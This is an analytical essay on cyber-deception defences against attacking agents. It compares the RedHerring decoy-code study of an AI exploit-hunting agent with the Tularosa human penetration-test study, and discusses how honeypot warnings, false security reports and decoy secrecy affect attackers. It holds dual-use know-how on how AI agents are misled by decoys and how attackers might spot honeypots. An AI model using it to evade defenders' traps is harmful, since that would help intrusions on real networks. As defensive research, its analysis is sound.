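RedHerring, the defence that adds harmless but dangerous-looking code to a program, provides the clearest evidence that suspicion can hinder an attacking agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that every way an agent can act on its suspicion of such a decoy has a drawback. It can keep checking and waste its budget, skip all code of that kind and miss real flaws in similar code, or report the flaw without proof and make its report less reliable. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring, then kept returning to the same code and submitted five failed attempts to exploit it.

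Warning the agent about decoys reduced their effect but did not eliminate it. Decoys took up about half of the agent's output without the warning and about 30% with it. The share of real flaws that the agent missed because of the decoys fell from 60.4% to 37.2%. The warned agent also found fewer flaws in code without decoys, so the 37.2% understates the combined effect of the decoys and the warning. This test covered only one model, the one most affected by decoys when unwarned.

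### The Tularosa study

Researchers had already studied whether deception works on human attackers who expect it. In the Tularosa study, professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the 139 participants. Every network had 50 real machines. About half of the testers also faced 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. Independently of this, about half read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

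One common way in was EternalBlue, a famous flaw in Windows that the organisers had left open on several machines. The table gives the average number of alerts from attempts to use it on real machines, and the average number of successful exploits of any kind that the testers reported:

| Group | People | EternalBlue alerts | Successes reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
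| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys combined with a warning hindered the testers most. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. Across networks with and without decoys, warned testers took an average of 175 minutes to aim an exploit at their first real machine, compared with 129 minutes for the others, but that difference could also be chance (*p* = 0.072). The analysis by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues therefore does not establish that awareness alone changes how attackers behave, although *Rouxii* cites the study as evidence that it does.

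Among the testers who faced decoys, those who had been warned set off the first alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. The warned testers also aimed exploits at twice as many decoys. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot", the tester reported.

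### Whether a warning would slow an agent

The RedHerring test had the same four conditions, so it is the closest comparison for agents, and its result looks different. The decoys took away a smaller share of the agent's finds when it had the warning. Whether the warning helped the agent overall depends on how much it cost when there were no decoys. Let *w* be the number of flaws the warned agent finds in clean code, as a share of what the unwarned agent finds there. With decoys present, the unwarned agent finds 0.396 of that amount and the warned agent finds 0.628*w*. The warning therefore leaves the attacker worse off only if

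0.628*w* < 0.396

which means that *w* has to be below about 0.63. A warning would have to cost the agent more than a third of its finds in clean code before a defender gained by giving it.

Agents on a live network become more cautious when told that honeypots are present. Cordeiro and colleagues asked their agents what they would do next, then asked again after giving this warning. Agents without specific knowledge switched from attack to avoidance in 23% of cases, and those with it in 40%. Some of the targets they chose to avoid were genuine services, but others were honeypots that an attacker should avoid, so only part of this caution was a loss to the attacker. The agents were also answering a question, and might have acted differently in an attack.

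Tracebit used such caution as a defence, with a false security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. This trick should work better on attackers that are more wary of decoys. But OpenAI's Astra usually reached an objective despite the report, so the strongest agents may be much harder to deter this way.

We have no good reason to expect an agent to lose time for the same reasons as a person. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute their results partly to frustration, confusion and reluctance to abandon a failing plan. An agent can also persist with a failing plan, but a few lines in its instructions may fix that. The human testers received only a vague warning and no help in telling decoys from real machines. Rouxii received that kind of help and did far better.

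### What secrecy is worth

Keeping decoys secret seems to help defenders fairly little. The warned testers made the least progress, and the warned code-searching agent still lost more than a third of its finds. Secrecy can produce better alarms, however. In the Tularosa study, 22 of the unwarned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 11 of the warned ones, and a login attempt is stronger evidence of an attack than a scan. The unwarned testers also repeated failed exploits far more often.

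The location of the decoys is much more useful to an attacker. An agent with a list of them could avoid every one without extra effort and without setting off an alarm. RedHerring shows that a defender may need to hide little else. Zhang and colleagues published the whole method, and an attacker can read all of the protected code. The defender keeps secret only the numbers that prove which paths are harmless, much as the user of a public encryption method keeps only the key secret.

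Ayzenshteyn and colleagues similarly argued that security through obscurity cannot last, and so released their payloads. They are right about the method, but their payloads and the common honeypots have nothing like a secret key. Every copy of a standard honeypot gives itself away by much the same signs, so one published description helps an attacker recognise thousands of them. If a defender writes new decoys for each network, or generates them as AgentSnare does, an attacker can learn less about them from other victims.

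Hiding the decoys' location can also mislead a company's own agents. One of Ghifiardi's legitimate agents fell for a decoy key because it had not been told that the key was false. A company could give its agents a list of decoys to avoid, but an intruder who got hold of their instructions would then have the list too. It is safer to limit what the company's agents can reach, so that they never come across the decoys.
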